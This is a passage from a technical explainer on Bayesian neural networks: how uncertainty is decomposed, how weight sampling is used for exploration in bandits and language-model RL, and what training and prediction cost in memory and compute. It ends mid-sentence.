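A small S also limits how the total entropy can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose there are two classes and the average probability of one is 98%, so the total entropy is 0.098. With five samples, the aleatoric part is smallest when four samples give that class 100% and one gives it 90%. The aleatoric part is then 0.065, about twice the epistemic part. With 50 samples, 49 could give the class 100% and one could give it 0%, which would make all of the entropy epistemic. Christensen and colleagues proved the general form of this limit for two classes and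 conjectured that it holds for more.

They suggest that the limit partly explains why measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks as networks grow, since larger networks make more confident predictions. In their image classification experiments, the epistemic share of total entropy fell to around 20% for the largest networks, with 41 million weights. They also left three classes out of training and tested how well each part of the entropy detected images from those classes. The aleatoric part often did better, although in theory the epistemic part should be the one to detect unfamiliar inputs.

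### When q or the model is wrong

Drawing more samples brings the average closer to the prediction under q, but it doesn't correct errors in q itself. If q is too narrow, the sampled weights give similar predictions and the mutual information is low, even when the data leave the weights very uncertain.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) expresses this as an equation. The average KL divergence from the sampled predictions to the target distribution equals the mutual information plus a "systematic gap", which is the divergence from the averaged prediction to the target. If every sample gives 0.9 and the target is 0.5, the mutual information is zero and the gap is 0.368 nats. The gap can't be calculated from the samples alone because it depends on the target. The same problem arises if no setting of the weights can represent the true relationship.

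### Disputes over the entropy split

Some critics argue that mutual information is the wrong measure even when q is right. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) consider a learner that knows nothing about the probability of a class and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The split gives 0.28 bits of epistemic and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, although one would expect nearly all of it to be epistemic. (One bit is 0.693 nats.) The samples 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a higher mutual information, 0.35 bits. A learner that has narrowed the options down to "certainly yes" and "certainly no" has the maximum, one bit. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

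Mutual information also depends on where the probabilities lie. It is 0.039 bits for a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.068 bits for one of equal width from 0.6 to 1. When a distribution spreads out around the same mean, total entropy stays fixed and the average entropy of the individual predictions can only fall, so mutual information can only rise. Their other objection, that it can fail to rise in this case, is mistaken because their example changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5.

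Wimmer and colleagues also ran experiments with ensembles of ten separately trained networks and with Gaussians fitted around a single trained network. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the data had not changed. The estimate therefore includes some uncertainty that comes from having too little training data. When they shrank images to about 3 by 3 pixels in another test, accuracy fell sharply, but in most cases the epistemic estimate barely changed. This is weaker evidence of a flaw in the estimates, because lost detail is largely a form of noise, which the epistemic estimate is not meant to measure.

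Defenders of mutual information dispute the intuition behind the ignorance example. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) finds several equally well-grounded answers to whether a learner with two opposite hypotheses left has maximal or minimal epistemic uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement, it is maximal. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that mutual information has drawbacks, but keeps it for its conceptual foundation and its success in active learning and in detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs.

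One alternative is to split the variance of each class probability p:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

For 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, this gives 0.25 = 0.143 + 0.107. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split on the grounds that it avoids the problems Wimmer and colleagues raised. The split does remove the dependence on location, but the main objection remains, because complete ignorance about two classes still has an epistemic variance of only 1/12, compared with 1/4 for two opposite certainties.

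Gillis and Trappenberg describe another measure, the average KL divergence between all pairs of predictions. It is more sensitive to disagreement, giving 0.586 nats for the same three samples, but it has no upper limit, and a single near-zero probability can dominate the average.

The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce is also disputed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can conflict with mutual information. In the paper's example, inputs come from two regions, A and B. Labels in A are coin flips, while all labels in B equal the same hidden bit. If all the training data come from A, the mutual information for a label in B stays at ln 2 however much data arrives, but a single observation from B would reduce it to zero.

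One reply is that "reducible" means reducible in principle by some kind of data. Young answers that people who use the definition in practice assume more data of the same kind. For instance, researchers often check an estimator by showing that epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows. High mutual information therefore does not guarantee that more of the same data will help. If a classifier has seen too few cats, more photographs of dogs may not improve its predictions about cats.

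*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats mutual information as an estimate of how much the entropy would fall with unlimited data, and warns that the estimate can be far off. It argues that mutual information works well in active learning because it approximates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the weights. It also argues that the choice between variance and entropy should depend on the decision at hand. Variance suits forecasts scored by squared error, and entropy suits those scored by negative log-likelihood.

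### Exploration with one set of weights

Weight samples can also guide an agent that learns by trial and error. In a contextual bandit problem, the agent observes a description of the situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, but doesn't observe the rewards the other actions would have given. It has to balance choosing the action that looks best (exploitation) against trying actions whose rewards are more uncertain (exploration).

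Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, handles this by acting on one random draw from the agent's beliefs. With Bayes by Backprop, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from q.
2. Observe the situation and predict the reward of every action with those weights.
3. Take the action with the highest predicted reward.
4. Observe the reward and update μ and ρ.

Blundell and colleagues correctly describe Thompson sampling as picking the action with the highest expected reward, but the algorithm they published has "minimises" by mistake. An action with an uncertain reward sometimes looks best in a random draw of the weights, so the agent tries it. As data accumulate, the draws become more alike and the agent explores less.

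"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" tests the method on a standard data set of mushrooms. The agent sees a mushroom's features and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one gives −35 half of the time and 5 otherwise, for an average of −15. Not eating gives 0. The score is regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knows which mushrooms are poisonous.

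Each agent had a network with two layers of 100 ReLU units, and after every decision it trained for 64 steps on its last 4,096 experiences. The Bayes by Backprop agent averaged the predictions of two weight samples per decision, which makes it explore less than it would with one sample. If its predicted reward for eating a mushroom had a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 5 across weight samples, it would eat the mushroom 16% of the time with one sample and 8% of the time with the average of two.

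The other agents were ε-greedy, which means they took a random action with a fixed probability (0%, 1% or 5%) and otherwise took the action that looked best. The 0% agent ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps and then did much better. The 5% agent explored too much. If half the mushrooms are poisonous, random actions at that rate lower the reward by an average of 0.25 points per step, however much the agent has learned. The Bayes by Backprop agent tried both actions from the start and soon made almost no mistakes.

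These results are averages over five runs of one task. The comparison also did not include an ε-greedy agent that explores less over time, which would have avoided permanently losing reward to random actions. Bandit tests by Riquelme and colleagues in 2018 were less favourable to Bayes by Backprop.

### Longer tasks: dialogue and language models

In a conversation, the reward may come only after many actions. *BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2016) applied Thompson sampling to an agent that books cinema tickets. At each turn, the agent chose among 39 actions, such as asking for the city or stating a start time. It gained 40 points for a successful booking, and lost 10 for a failure and 1 for every turn. Its network used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action.

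They trained the agents with a simulated user. In one version the task stayed the same, and in the other, new film attributes kept appearing. The success rates over 10,000 simulated dialogues, averaged over five runs, were:

| Exploration method | Fixed task | Growing task |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling with Bayes by Backprop | 50.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary network with a bonus for surprising outcomes | 38.9% | 37.5% |
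| ε-greedy | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| Boltzmann (random choice that favours higher estimates) | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Bootstrap (several estimates trained on resampled data) | 25.2% | 31.7% |

The advantage is much larger than in the mushroom test, and the comparison covers more methods. But every agent, including the Bayesian one, failed to learn unless Lipton and colleagues first filled its memory with 100 dialogues from a simple rule-based program that succeeded 18.3% of the time. Uncertainty about the weights encourages an agent to try different actions, but it gives little guidance towards a reward that the agent has never seen.

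A similar problem arises when language models learn from questions with checkable answers. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, the model learns nothing from that question. Raising the sampling temperature makes the answers more varied but preserves the ranking of possible next words. For example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. Changing the weights can change which word is most likely.

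Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, drew weights from a Gaussian learned with IVON, a newer variational optimiser, and tested this on two models with 7 billion weights. Their best method used four weight samples per problem, each of which wrote four of the 16 answers in a group. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

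| Training method | OLMo 3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| One weight sample per training step | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| Four weight samples per group | 44.0% | 46.9% |

Using four weight samples improved on GRPO by 1.1 and 1.5 points, which are about 1.5 and 2.9 times the standard errors of those gains. On a programming benchmark, the OLMo score rose from 13.8% to 15.2%. The improvement is modest, and a single weight sample did not reliably help.

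Training was sensitive to the amount of noise. With OLMo and four samples, a tenfold increase in the noise variance made training collapse to a score of zero, and a tenfold decrease lowered the score to 41.4%, below GRPO. Fixed noise of a similar size, equal for all weights, also did worse than GRPO, which suggests that learning the variances during training mattered. Starting from variances learned in an earlier training stage made no clear difference, perhaps because that stage had barely changed them. Training with several weight samples took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO, although the number of answers was the same. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the delay to the software, which had to load new weights between small batches of problems and so ran fewer problems in parallel.

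## Why training takes more time and memory

Bayes by Backprop stores two numbers for each weight, μ and ρ, and the extra memory this takes is the same in every training step. The extra computation grows with S, the number of weight samples per step, because each sample needs its own random numbers, forward pass and backward pass.

| Part of a training step | Ordinary network | Bayes by Backprop |
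|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 number per weight | 2 numbers per weight |
| Gradients | 1 per weight | 2 per weight |
| State of the Adam optimiser | 2 per weight | 4 per weight |
| Drawn weights and their noise | None | 2 per weight for each sample in memory |
| Forward and backward passes | 1 of each | S of each |
| Activations | 1 set | 1 set if the samples run in turn, S sets if they run together |
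| KL term | None, or weight decay | Once with a closed formula, S times if sampled |
| Loading the minibatch | Once | Once |

Adam is a widely used form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. It keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. The outputs of the network's layers, called activations, stay in memory until the backward pass has used them.

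A separate uncertainty for every weight requires at least about twice as many parameters. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, points out that a Gaussian with correlations between weights needs memory that grows with the square of the number of weights. For 100 million weights, the correlations would fill 20 petabytes. With independent weights, memory and sampling time grow only in proportion to the number of weights.

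### The memory of a network with 100 million weights

A 32-bit number takes up four bytes, so one number per weight comes to 0.4 GB. Leaving out activations, training with Adam then needs:

| Stored during training | Ordinary network | Bayes by Backprop, one weight sample |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.4 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Gradients | 0.4 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 0.8 GB | 1.6 GB |
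| Drawn weights w | – | 0.4 GB |
| Noise ε | – | 0.4 GB |
| Total | 1.6 GB | 4.0 GB |

The total for the first three rows doubles from 1.6 to 3.2 GB. The drawn weights w and their noise ε bring overall memory use to 2.5 times that of the ordinary network. Both have to stay in memory during the forward pass because the backward pass uses w to pass the error back to the previous layer and ε to turn the gradient for w into the gradient for ρ.

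The ratio depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent keeps no running averages, so the totals are 0.8 GB for the ordinary network and 2.4 GB for the Bayesian one, a ratio of three. Programs often also store values that the table omits, such as σ and intermediate results for the KL term. A prior centred on the weights of a pretrained network adds another 0.4 GB, since those weights must stay in memory for comparison.

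If several weight samples run together, each extra one adds 0.8 GB, so eight samples take 9.6 GB, not counting activations. Running the samples one after another avoids this. After each backward pass, the program adds the new gradients to the stored ones and discards w and ε. The total then stays at 4.0 GB for any number of samples S, but the passes no longer run in parallel.

Activations change the ratio because they depend on the size of the minibatch and the architecture, and not on how many numbers describe each weight. With one sample, a Bayesian network has the same activations as an ordinary one. The more memory they take, the less the extra 2.4 GB matters:

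| Activations of one pass | Ordinary network | One sample, or eight in turn | Ratio | Eight samples together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 2.6 GB | 5.0 GB | 1.9 | 17.6 GB |
| 4 GB | 5.6 GB | 8.0 GB | 1.4 | 41.6 GB |
| 16 GB | 17.6 GB | 20.0 GB | 1.1 | 137.6 GB |

When activations take up most of the memory, training with one weight sample at a time needs little more memory than ordinary training, but running eight samples together needs nearly eight times as much.

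### Where the time goes

In a fully connected layer, each weight takes part in about six arithmetic operations per training example. The forward pass uses one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass uses two of each. A minibatch of 128 examples therefore requires about 768 operations per weight.

For each weight, Bayes by Backprop also draws a random number, applies the softplus function, does a multiplication and an addition, and computes the KL term, which together take perhaps a few dozen operations. All the examples in a minibatch can share one weight sample, so this extra work does not grow with the size of the minibatch. It would dominate with one example at a time, but it is small next to 768 operations per weight. It matters even less in a convolutional layer, because the layer applies each weight at many positions in the image.

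Operation counts understate the overhead. Drawing the weights takes little arithmetic for each number the processor reads or writes, so memory speed often limits how fast this runs. With 100 million weights and 391 minibatches per epoch, training draws about 39 billion random numbers per epoch, even with a single sample per step.

Each extra weight sample requires another pass through the network, which is the part of training that takes the most computation. But extra samples also make the gradient less noisy, which can reduce the number of training steps needed.

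Blundell and colleagues found that an iteration of Bayes by Backprop took about twice as long as one with dropout. Both methods converged at similar rates on MNIST, so the whole training run also took about twice as long. Plain SGD converged fastest but then overfitted. Blundell and colleagues did not say how many weight samples they used per gradient for this timing, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from extra passes through the network.

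Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, timed much larger image classifiers. One was ResNet-101, a convolutional network with about 43 million parameters, and the other was ViT-L/32, a transformer with about 305 million. The variational training used independent Gaussians and the same kind of draw as Bayes by Backprop. With minibatches of 16 images on one V100 GPU, the measurements per iteration were:

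| Network | Time, ordinary | Time, variational | Memory, ordinary | Memory, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.126 s | 0.246 s | 0.30 GB | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.203 s | 0.301 s | 2.09 GB | 6.85 GB |

Training time rose by a factor of 1.9 for the convolutional network and 1.5 for the other network, and memory use more than tripled for both. The convolutional network slowed down more even though it reuses its weights, so operation counts alone do not predict running time.

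The memory figures are hard to interpret. In 32-bit numbers, the ordinary transformer's weights and gradients alone would take 2.44 GB, more than the 2.09 GB reported, so the measurements must either leave out part of the memory or be based on lower-precision numbers. The paper also gives both one and five as its default number of weight samples.

Kim also measured how time grows with the number of samples, using a different variational method on the same transformer. A minibatch took 0.10 seconds with one sample, 0.43 with five and 3.90 with fifty. Fifty samples took 38 times as long as one, so time grew nearly in proportion to the number of samples. The one-sample time is only half the 0.203 seconds reported for ordinary training, so the two sets of timings probably come from different conditions and only the trend is informative.

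### Compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Variational training takes more computation than ordinary training but less than Markov chain sampling. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured variational training and sampling on a 16-core processor. The sampling method was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (called hybrid Monte Carlo when Neal used it in 1992) with NUTS, an extension that automatically sets the length of each path.

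The networks had one to five hidden layers of 25 to 200 units, and the standard network had only about 5,000 weights. Klein ran variational training for 150 epochs, and drew 50 samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo after 100 warm-up steps. Variational training needed about a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For both methods, the number of operations grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network and the size of the data set. The result was nearly the same in three software packages, so it does not depend on one implementation.

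The gap arises because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a path of many small steps through the space of weights to reach each new sample, and every step requires a full forward and backward pass. Larger networks often need longer paths and smaller steps, so the time per sample rose steeply with network size, while the time per epoch of variational training rose almost linearly. In Klein's experiments, even LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, was too large for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to be practical.

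The factor of a hundred applies to these fixed budgets. Neither method ran long enough to converge, so the experiment does not measure how much work each needs to reach a given quality.

Klein also found that memory speed limited both methods, because the processor spent more time waiting for data than calculating. Faster arithmetic would therefore help little, and moving less data would help more.

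### The cost of moving the noise

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Shift-BNN*, traced much of this data movement to the noise. They studied Bayesian versions of five image classifiers, from a small fully connected network to VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on an accelerator chip built for training neural networks. Such a chip has a small, fast memory and stores the rest of its data in slower external memory. Reading from external memory takes far more energy than a multiplication.

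Training Bayesian networks with eight weight samples moved on average 9.1 times as much data to and from external memory as training the matching ordinary networks. With 32 samples, it moved 35.3 times as much, and energy use and training time both rose more than 30-fold. For VGG-16 with 16 samples, one training step on a single image moved 22.6 GB.

The noise ε accounted for 71% of this traffic on average, the means and standard deviations for 16% and the activations for 12%. Every sample needs a separate ε for each weight, while all samples share each weight's μ and σ. The noise is also too large for the chip's own memory, so the chip writes it to external memory in the forward pass and reads it back in the backward pass.

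These shares apply to processing one training example at a time, where the weights took up on average 122 times as much space as the activations. A larger minibatch has more activations but can use the same noise, so the noise would make up a smaller share of the traffic.

The accelerator generates the noise a second time instead of storing it. It produces random numbers with a shift register, a row of 256 bits that moves along one place at each step. The last bit drops out, and a new first bit is made by combining several of the old bits with XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The number of ones in the register approximately follows a Gaussian with mean 128 and standard deviation 8, which is easy to rescale.

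XOR is reversible, so the register can also run backwards. Suppose a four-bit register holds 1011 and the new bit is the XOR of the last two bits. These are equal, so the new bit is 0 and the register becomes 0101. To go back, the hardware shifts the bits the other way, which restores 101 and leaves the last place open. The XOR of the first and last bits of 0101 is 1, which fills that place and restores 1011.

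Backpropagation works from the last layer to the first, so it needs the noise in the opposite order from the forward pass. A register running backwards delivers it in that order, with exactly the same values. The main results, compared with the same accelerator without this technique, were:

| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Memory used in training, 16 samples | 76% lower |
| Energy efficiency | 4.9 times as high |
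| Training speed, all five networks | 1.6 times as high |
| Training speed, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 | 1.18 times as high |

Convolutional networks gained little speed because the accelerator can move noise while it calculates, and convolutions take longer to calculate. The energy savings do not depend on this overlap.

In the design that Wan and colleagues describe, each step replaces only one of the register's 256 bits, and each weight uses the next state. The noise values of neighbouring weights therefore differ by at most an eighth of a standard deviation, although Bayes by Backprop assumes independent noise. Accuracy matched that of a standard software implementation, but Wan and colleagues did not test whether the networks' uncertainty was equally good.

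Storing values as shorter numbers reduces both memory use and data traffic. In the same study, going from 32 to 16 bits lowered accuracy by an average of 0.31 percentage points. At 8 bits, two of the five networks hardly converged.

On an ordinary GPU, software can make a similar saving by storing only the random number generator's seed and drawing the same numbers again in the backward pass. In the example with 100 million weights, this would save the 0.4 GB of noise per sample. Recomputing w from the regenerated noise would save another 0.4 GB. Neither step reduces the memory used by activations.

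### Spreading the samples over several GPUs

In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) used Bayes by Backprop to train a weather model with over 200 million parameters. The model takes a global map of the atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. On a GPU with 40 GB of memory, they could fit only one data item and two weight samples at a time, and an epoch took about 40 hours. The main obstacle was probably the memory needed for activations.

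If training used 32-bit numbers and Adam, the parameters, gradients and running averages for 200 million weights took 6.4 GB. Two weight samples with their noise took another 3.2 GB, leaving about 30 GB. A third sample did not fit, so the activations and other working data must have taken roughly 10 to 15 GB per sample.

The usual way to train on several GPUs is data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the minibatch. Sharma and Jennings (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Scale*, tested distributed training of Bayesian VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks on a Cray supercomputer. But data parallelism cannot reduce memory use further once each GPU processes only one example. It also makes the combined minibatch larger, and in the experience of Özdemir and colleagues, this starts to hurt weather models at around 8 to 16 examples.

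Their alternative divides the weight samples among the GPUs:

1. Every GPU holds the same μ and ρ and loads the same minibatch.
2. Each GPU draws its share of the weight samples, using its own random seed.
3. Each GPU runs the forward and backward passes for its samples and computes the gradients for μ and ρ.
4. The GPUs average their gradients and all make the same update.

This divides the costs that grow with S among the GPUs. Each GPU still holds a full copy of the parameters, gradients and optimiser state, so the weather model needs 6.4 GB for them on every GPU, however many are used.

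One test of how well the method scales added samples and GPUs in proportion, so perfect scaling would keep the time per epoch constant. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, efficiency stayed almost constant from one GPU to 16. For a weather model with two samples per GPU, it was above 90% on up to four GPUs and fell to 80% on eight. Each machine in the cluster had four GPUs, so slower communication between machines may explain the drop.

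At 80% efficiency, an epoch takes about 50 hours with 16 samples on eight GPUs, compared with 40 hours with two samples on one GPU. Özdemir and colleagues consider 16 samples impossible without the method. A single GPU could in principle process the 16 samples two at a time and add up the gradients, but an epoch would then take around 320 hours.

Sampling parallelism is less effective at speeding up a fixed amount of work. With 16 samples on CIFAR-10, data parallelism came close to the ideal speedup when each GPU had a full load, while sampling parallelism fell short because every GPU had to load all the data.

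An advantage of the repeated loading was that each GPU could randomly crop and mirror the same minibatch in its own way, as is usual when training image classifiers. Accuracy then rose faster per epoch, and the total time to reach a given accuracy was about the same as with data parallelism. Learning was slower when all the GPUs used identical copies, which suggests that the variety of images caused the improvement. Calibration error was also lower, at 0.05 compared with 0.15 for the largest minibatch, but this too probably reflects the images more than the weight samples.

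Splitting the weight samples across GPUs is exact for some loss functions and approximate for others. In Bayes by Backprop, the likelihood cost is the average of the weight samples' losses, so each GPU can compute the gradient for its own samples, and averaging these gradients introduces no error. Some programs instead average the predictions first and then compute one loss. Suppose two weight samples assign the correct class probabilities of 90% and 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. If each sample is on its own GPU, the average of the two losses is 1.20, the same loss as a prediction of 30% would give.

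The weather model's loss needed several predictions at once, so each GPU had to process at least two samples. To compute this loss exactly, the GPUs would also have had to exchange the means and standard deviations of their predictions. Özdemir and colleagues averaged only the gradients and report that training behaved very similarly in practice.

Small networks benefit least from training across several GPUs. One electricity forecasting network had two hidden layers of 128 units and was trained with dropout in place of Gaussian weights. Its training efficiency dropped sharply beyond four GPUs, because passes through such a small network are so quick that exchanging gradients takes up much of the time. Özdemir and colleagues advise against using the method for networks like this.

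## Why each prediction costs more

A Bayesian neural network that averages S weight samples runs S forward passes for every prediction, and each pass needs a new random value for every weight. Unlike training, which happens once, this computation is repeated for every input.

Predicting with sampled weights affects latency (the time from an input to its prediction), throughput (predictions per second), energy and storage by different amounts. A GPU with spare capacity can run 20 weight samples in parallel and answer almost as quickly as with one. It still does 20 times the arithmetic, which uses more energy and leaves less capacity for other inputs. Storage doubles but doesn't grow with the number of samples, because a program can discard each set of weights after its pass.

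### An example with 20 samples

In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) counted the parameters and arithmetic operations of a convolutional network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. One GFLOP is a billion operations.

| | Ordinary network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 2.25 million | 4.5 million |
| Storage in 32-bit numbers | 9 MB | 18 MB |
| Operations per forward pass | 0.30 GFLOPs | 0.34 GFLOPs |
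| Forward passes per prediction | 1 | 20 |
| Operations per prediction | 0.30 GFLOPs | 6.8 GFLOPs |

A Bayesian prediction therefore takes about 23 times as many operations as an ordinary one. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 20 passes. Drawing the weights adds 0.04 GFLOPs to each pass, or about 18 operations per weight, compared with about 133 for using each weight at many positions in the image. If many images share the same weight samples, drawing them adds almost no operations per image, but each image still needs 20 passes, or 6 GFLOPs.

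### Why batching helps less

Processors are fastest when they use each weight many times after reading it from memory. If an ordinary network classifies 20 photographs together, it reads its 2.25 million weights once and applies each to all 20. Classifying one photograph with 20 weight samples takes the same number of passes but involves 45 million different weights. The program has to generate them all, which may take longer than computing the predictions. The slowdown is greatest in fully connected layers, because with a single input, drawing a weight takes more work than using it.

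Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, timed a small fully connected classifier on an ARM Cortex-A72, a processor for embedded devices. With 30 weight samples, classifying one image took 598 milliseconds and classifying a batch of 100 took 775. The batch took only 30% longer because all 100 images shared the same 30 sets of weights. Thirty passes through a compiled ordinary network of the same kind would take less than 3 milliseconds for one image, so drawing weights and software overhead must account for nearly all of the 598 milliseconds.

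Large batches therefore suit a program that processes an archive of photographs, but they do not help a camera that must react to each image as it arrives.

### How many samples are enough

The number of samples needed depends on what the prediction is for. If only the most probable class matters, a few are often enough. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) gives a stopping rule for this case. As samples are drawn, the method updates a lower and an upper bound on each class's average probability, and it stops once the leading class's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others. The bounds hold at every step at once with a probability of at least 95%. An ordinary confidence interval would not work here, because checking it repeatedly raises the chance of stopping on a random fluctuation.

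They tested the rule on 1,000 CIFAR-100 photographs with a limit of 200 samples per image, and compared the chosen class with the one from a separate average of 1,000 samples. The times are for an A100 GPU:

| Samples per image | Time per image | Same class as the 1,000-sample average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.125 s | 98.4% |
| 136 | 0.566 s | 99.8% |
| 200 | 0.813 s | 99.8% |
| Stopping rule, 48.6 on average | 0.253 s | 99.8% |

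Half of the images needed at most 24 samples, while a quarter needed 183 or more. About 10% were still undecided at the limit, and for these the rule returned the leading class without a guarantee. The rule is more than twice as fast as taking 136 samples for every image, the smallest fixed number that matches the 1,000-sample average equally often. But a fixed 30 samples takes half as long as the rule and disagrees with that average on only 14 more images in 1,000. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so a guaranteed class can still be wrong. The weights came from a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian fitted around an already trained network, and a wider or narrower distribution would need different numbers of samples.

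Estimating class probabilities well can take more samples than ranking the classes well. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) used 64 samples for their main image results with the variational optimiser IVON. On CIFAR-10, extra samples kept improving accuracy and NLL, but by less and less. With a GPT-2 language model, averaging improved the predictions only with more than eight samples. This is probably because each sampled network is a noisy copy of the mean-weight network and predicts slightly worse on its own, so averaging only a few does not make up for the noise.

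Estimates of epistemic uncertainty need the most samples. In a test by Klein and colleagues, the aleatoric part of the entropy hardly changed with the number of samples, but the mutual information, which measures the epistemic part, needed many more to become reliable, especially when a digit classifier was given pictures of clothes. They regard 30 samples as the low end of the useful range.

### What the mean weights leave out

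There are several ways to avoid fresh samples. For the network in Huang's example, they compare as follows:

| Method | Forward passes | Stored numbers | Random weights drawn per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fresh weight samples | 20 | 4.5 million | 45 million |
| 20 stored weight samples | 20 | 45 million | None |
| Mean weights only | 1 | 2.25 million | None |
| One distilled network of the same size | 1 | 2.25 million | None |
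| Means and variances in one pass | 1, with about three times the arithmetic | 4.5 million | None |

The simplest is to set every weight to its mean μ and discard the standard deviations. Prediction then costs exactly as much as with an ordinary network. Shen and colleagues measured what is lost, and in each cell below the first number is for the mean weights and the second for the average of 64 samples:

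| Network and data | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.30% / 77.46% | 0.884 / 0.869 | 0.035 / 0.022 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 62.41% / 62.68% | 1.776 / 1.528 | 0.150 / 0.019 |
| PreResNet-110, TinyImageNet | 60.85% / 61.25% | 1.584 / 1.550 | 0.053 / 0.049 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.51% / 75.14% | 1.284 / 0.912 | 0.152 / 0.021 |

Using only the mean weights hardly reduces accuracy, but it can make calibration much worse, by an amount that varies between networks. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 with mean weights was worse calibrated than the same network trained with plain SGD, which had an ECE of 0.113. A Bayesian network used this way may therefore lose all of its calibration benefit. The mean weights also give only one prediction per input, so epistemic uncertainty can't be estimated from disagreement between predictions.

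### Storing the samples or distilling them

A program can draw the weight samples once and store them to avoid generating random numbers for each prediction, but it still needs the extra passes and uses more memory. In Huang's example, 20 stored sets contain 45 million numbers, ten times as many as the means and standard deviations. Klein and colleagues consider this kind of storage impractical on embedded devices. Storing the samples can also increase data traffic, because a program that draws weights as it goes can read μ and σ once and make all 20 values from them, instead of reading 20 stored values.

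Reusing stored weight samples makes predictions repeatable, but an unlucky set then affects every input in the same way. Drawing new samples for each input gives errors that vary from one input to the next.

Distillation avoids the repeated passes too. The Bayesian network first predicts on many inputs, and a single ordinary network then learns to reproduce the averaged probabilities. If three weight samples give a class 90%, 50% and 10%, the new network learns to output 50%. This requires another round of training, and the new network cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty unless it also learns to output each one.

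The new network may not be well calibrated either. Huang gives an example in which a small network trained to imitate a large one did not inherit its calibration. One remedy in the thesis is a cascade, in which the small network handles the inputs on which its decision is likely to match the large network's and passes the rest to the large one. Most predictions then need much less computation, but the large network has to remain available.

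### Means and variances in one pass

Klein and colleagues use a method called the probabilistic forward pass, which replaces sampling with a calculation. It treats every value inside the network as a Gaussian and works out its mean and variance layer by layer. Suppose a unit adds up inputs with means m and variances v, using weights with means μ and standard deviations σ. The sum then has

mean = Σ μm

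variance = Σ [ σ²(m² + v) + μ²v ]

The first part of the variance comes from the unit's own weights, and the second passes on uncertainty from earlier layers. If the sum has mean M and standard deviation s, the output of a ReLU unit has

mean = M Φ(M/s) + s φ(M/s)

mean square = (M² + s²) Φ(M/s) + M s φ(M/s)

where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ is the probability below a given value. Subtracting the squared mean from the mean square gives the variance for the next layer.

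For example, suppose a unit has the known inputs 1 and 2, and weights with means 0.5 and −0.25 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2. The weighted sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.17. After the ReLU, the mean is 0.16 and the variance is 0.058. If the unit used only the mean weights, it would output 0, which is below its average output because the ReLU replaces negative sums with 0.

These formulas give the right mean and variance for this unit, but the calculation for the next layer assumes that the unit's output is Gaussian, even though it is exactly zero half of the time. The method also assumes that the units of a layer are independent, which is wrong from the second layer on because the units share uncertain inputs.

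The network outputs a mean and a variance for each class score. Klein and colleagues draw random scores from Gaussians with these means and variances, apply softmax to each draw, and use the results to compute the entropy and mutual information without another pass through the network.

Training this way from the start worked poorly for larger networks. They therefore trained with weight samples first, rescaled all the variances by a common factor, and then fine-tuned the network with the one-pass method. The AUROC in this comparison measures how well each network detected images of an unfamiliar kind:

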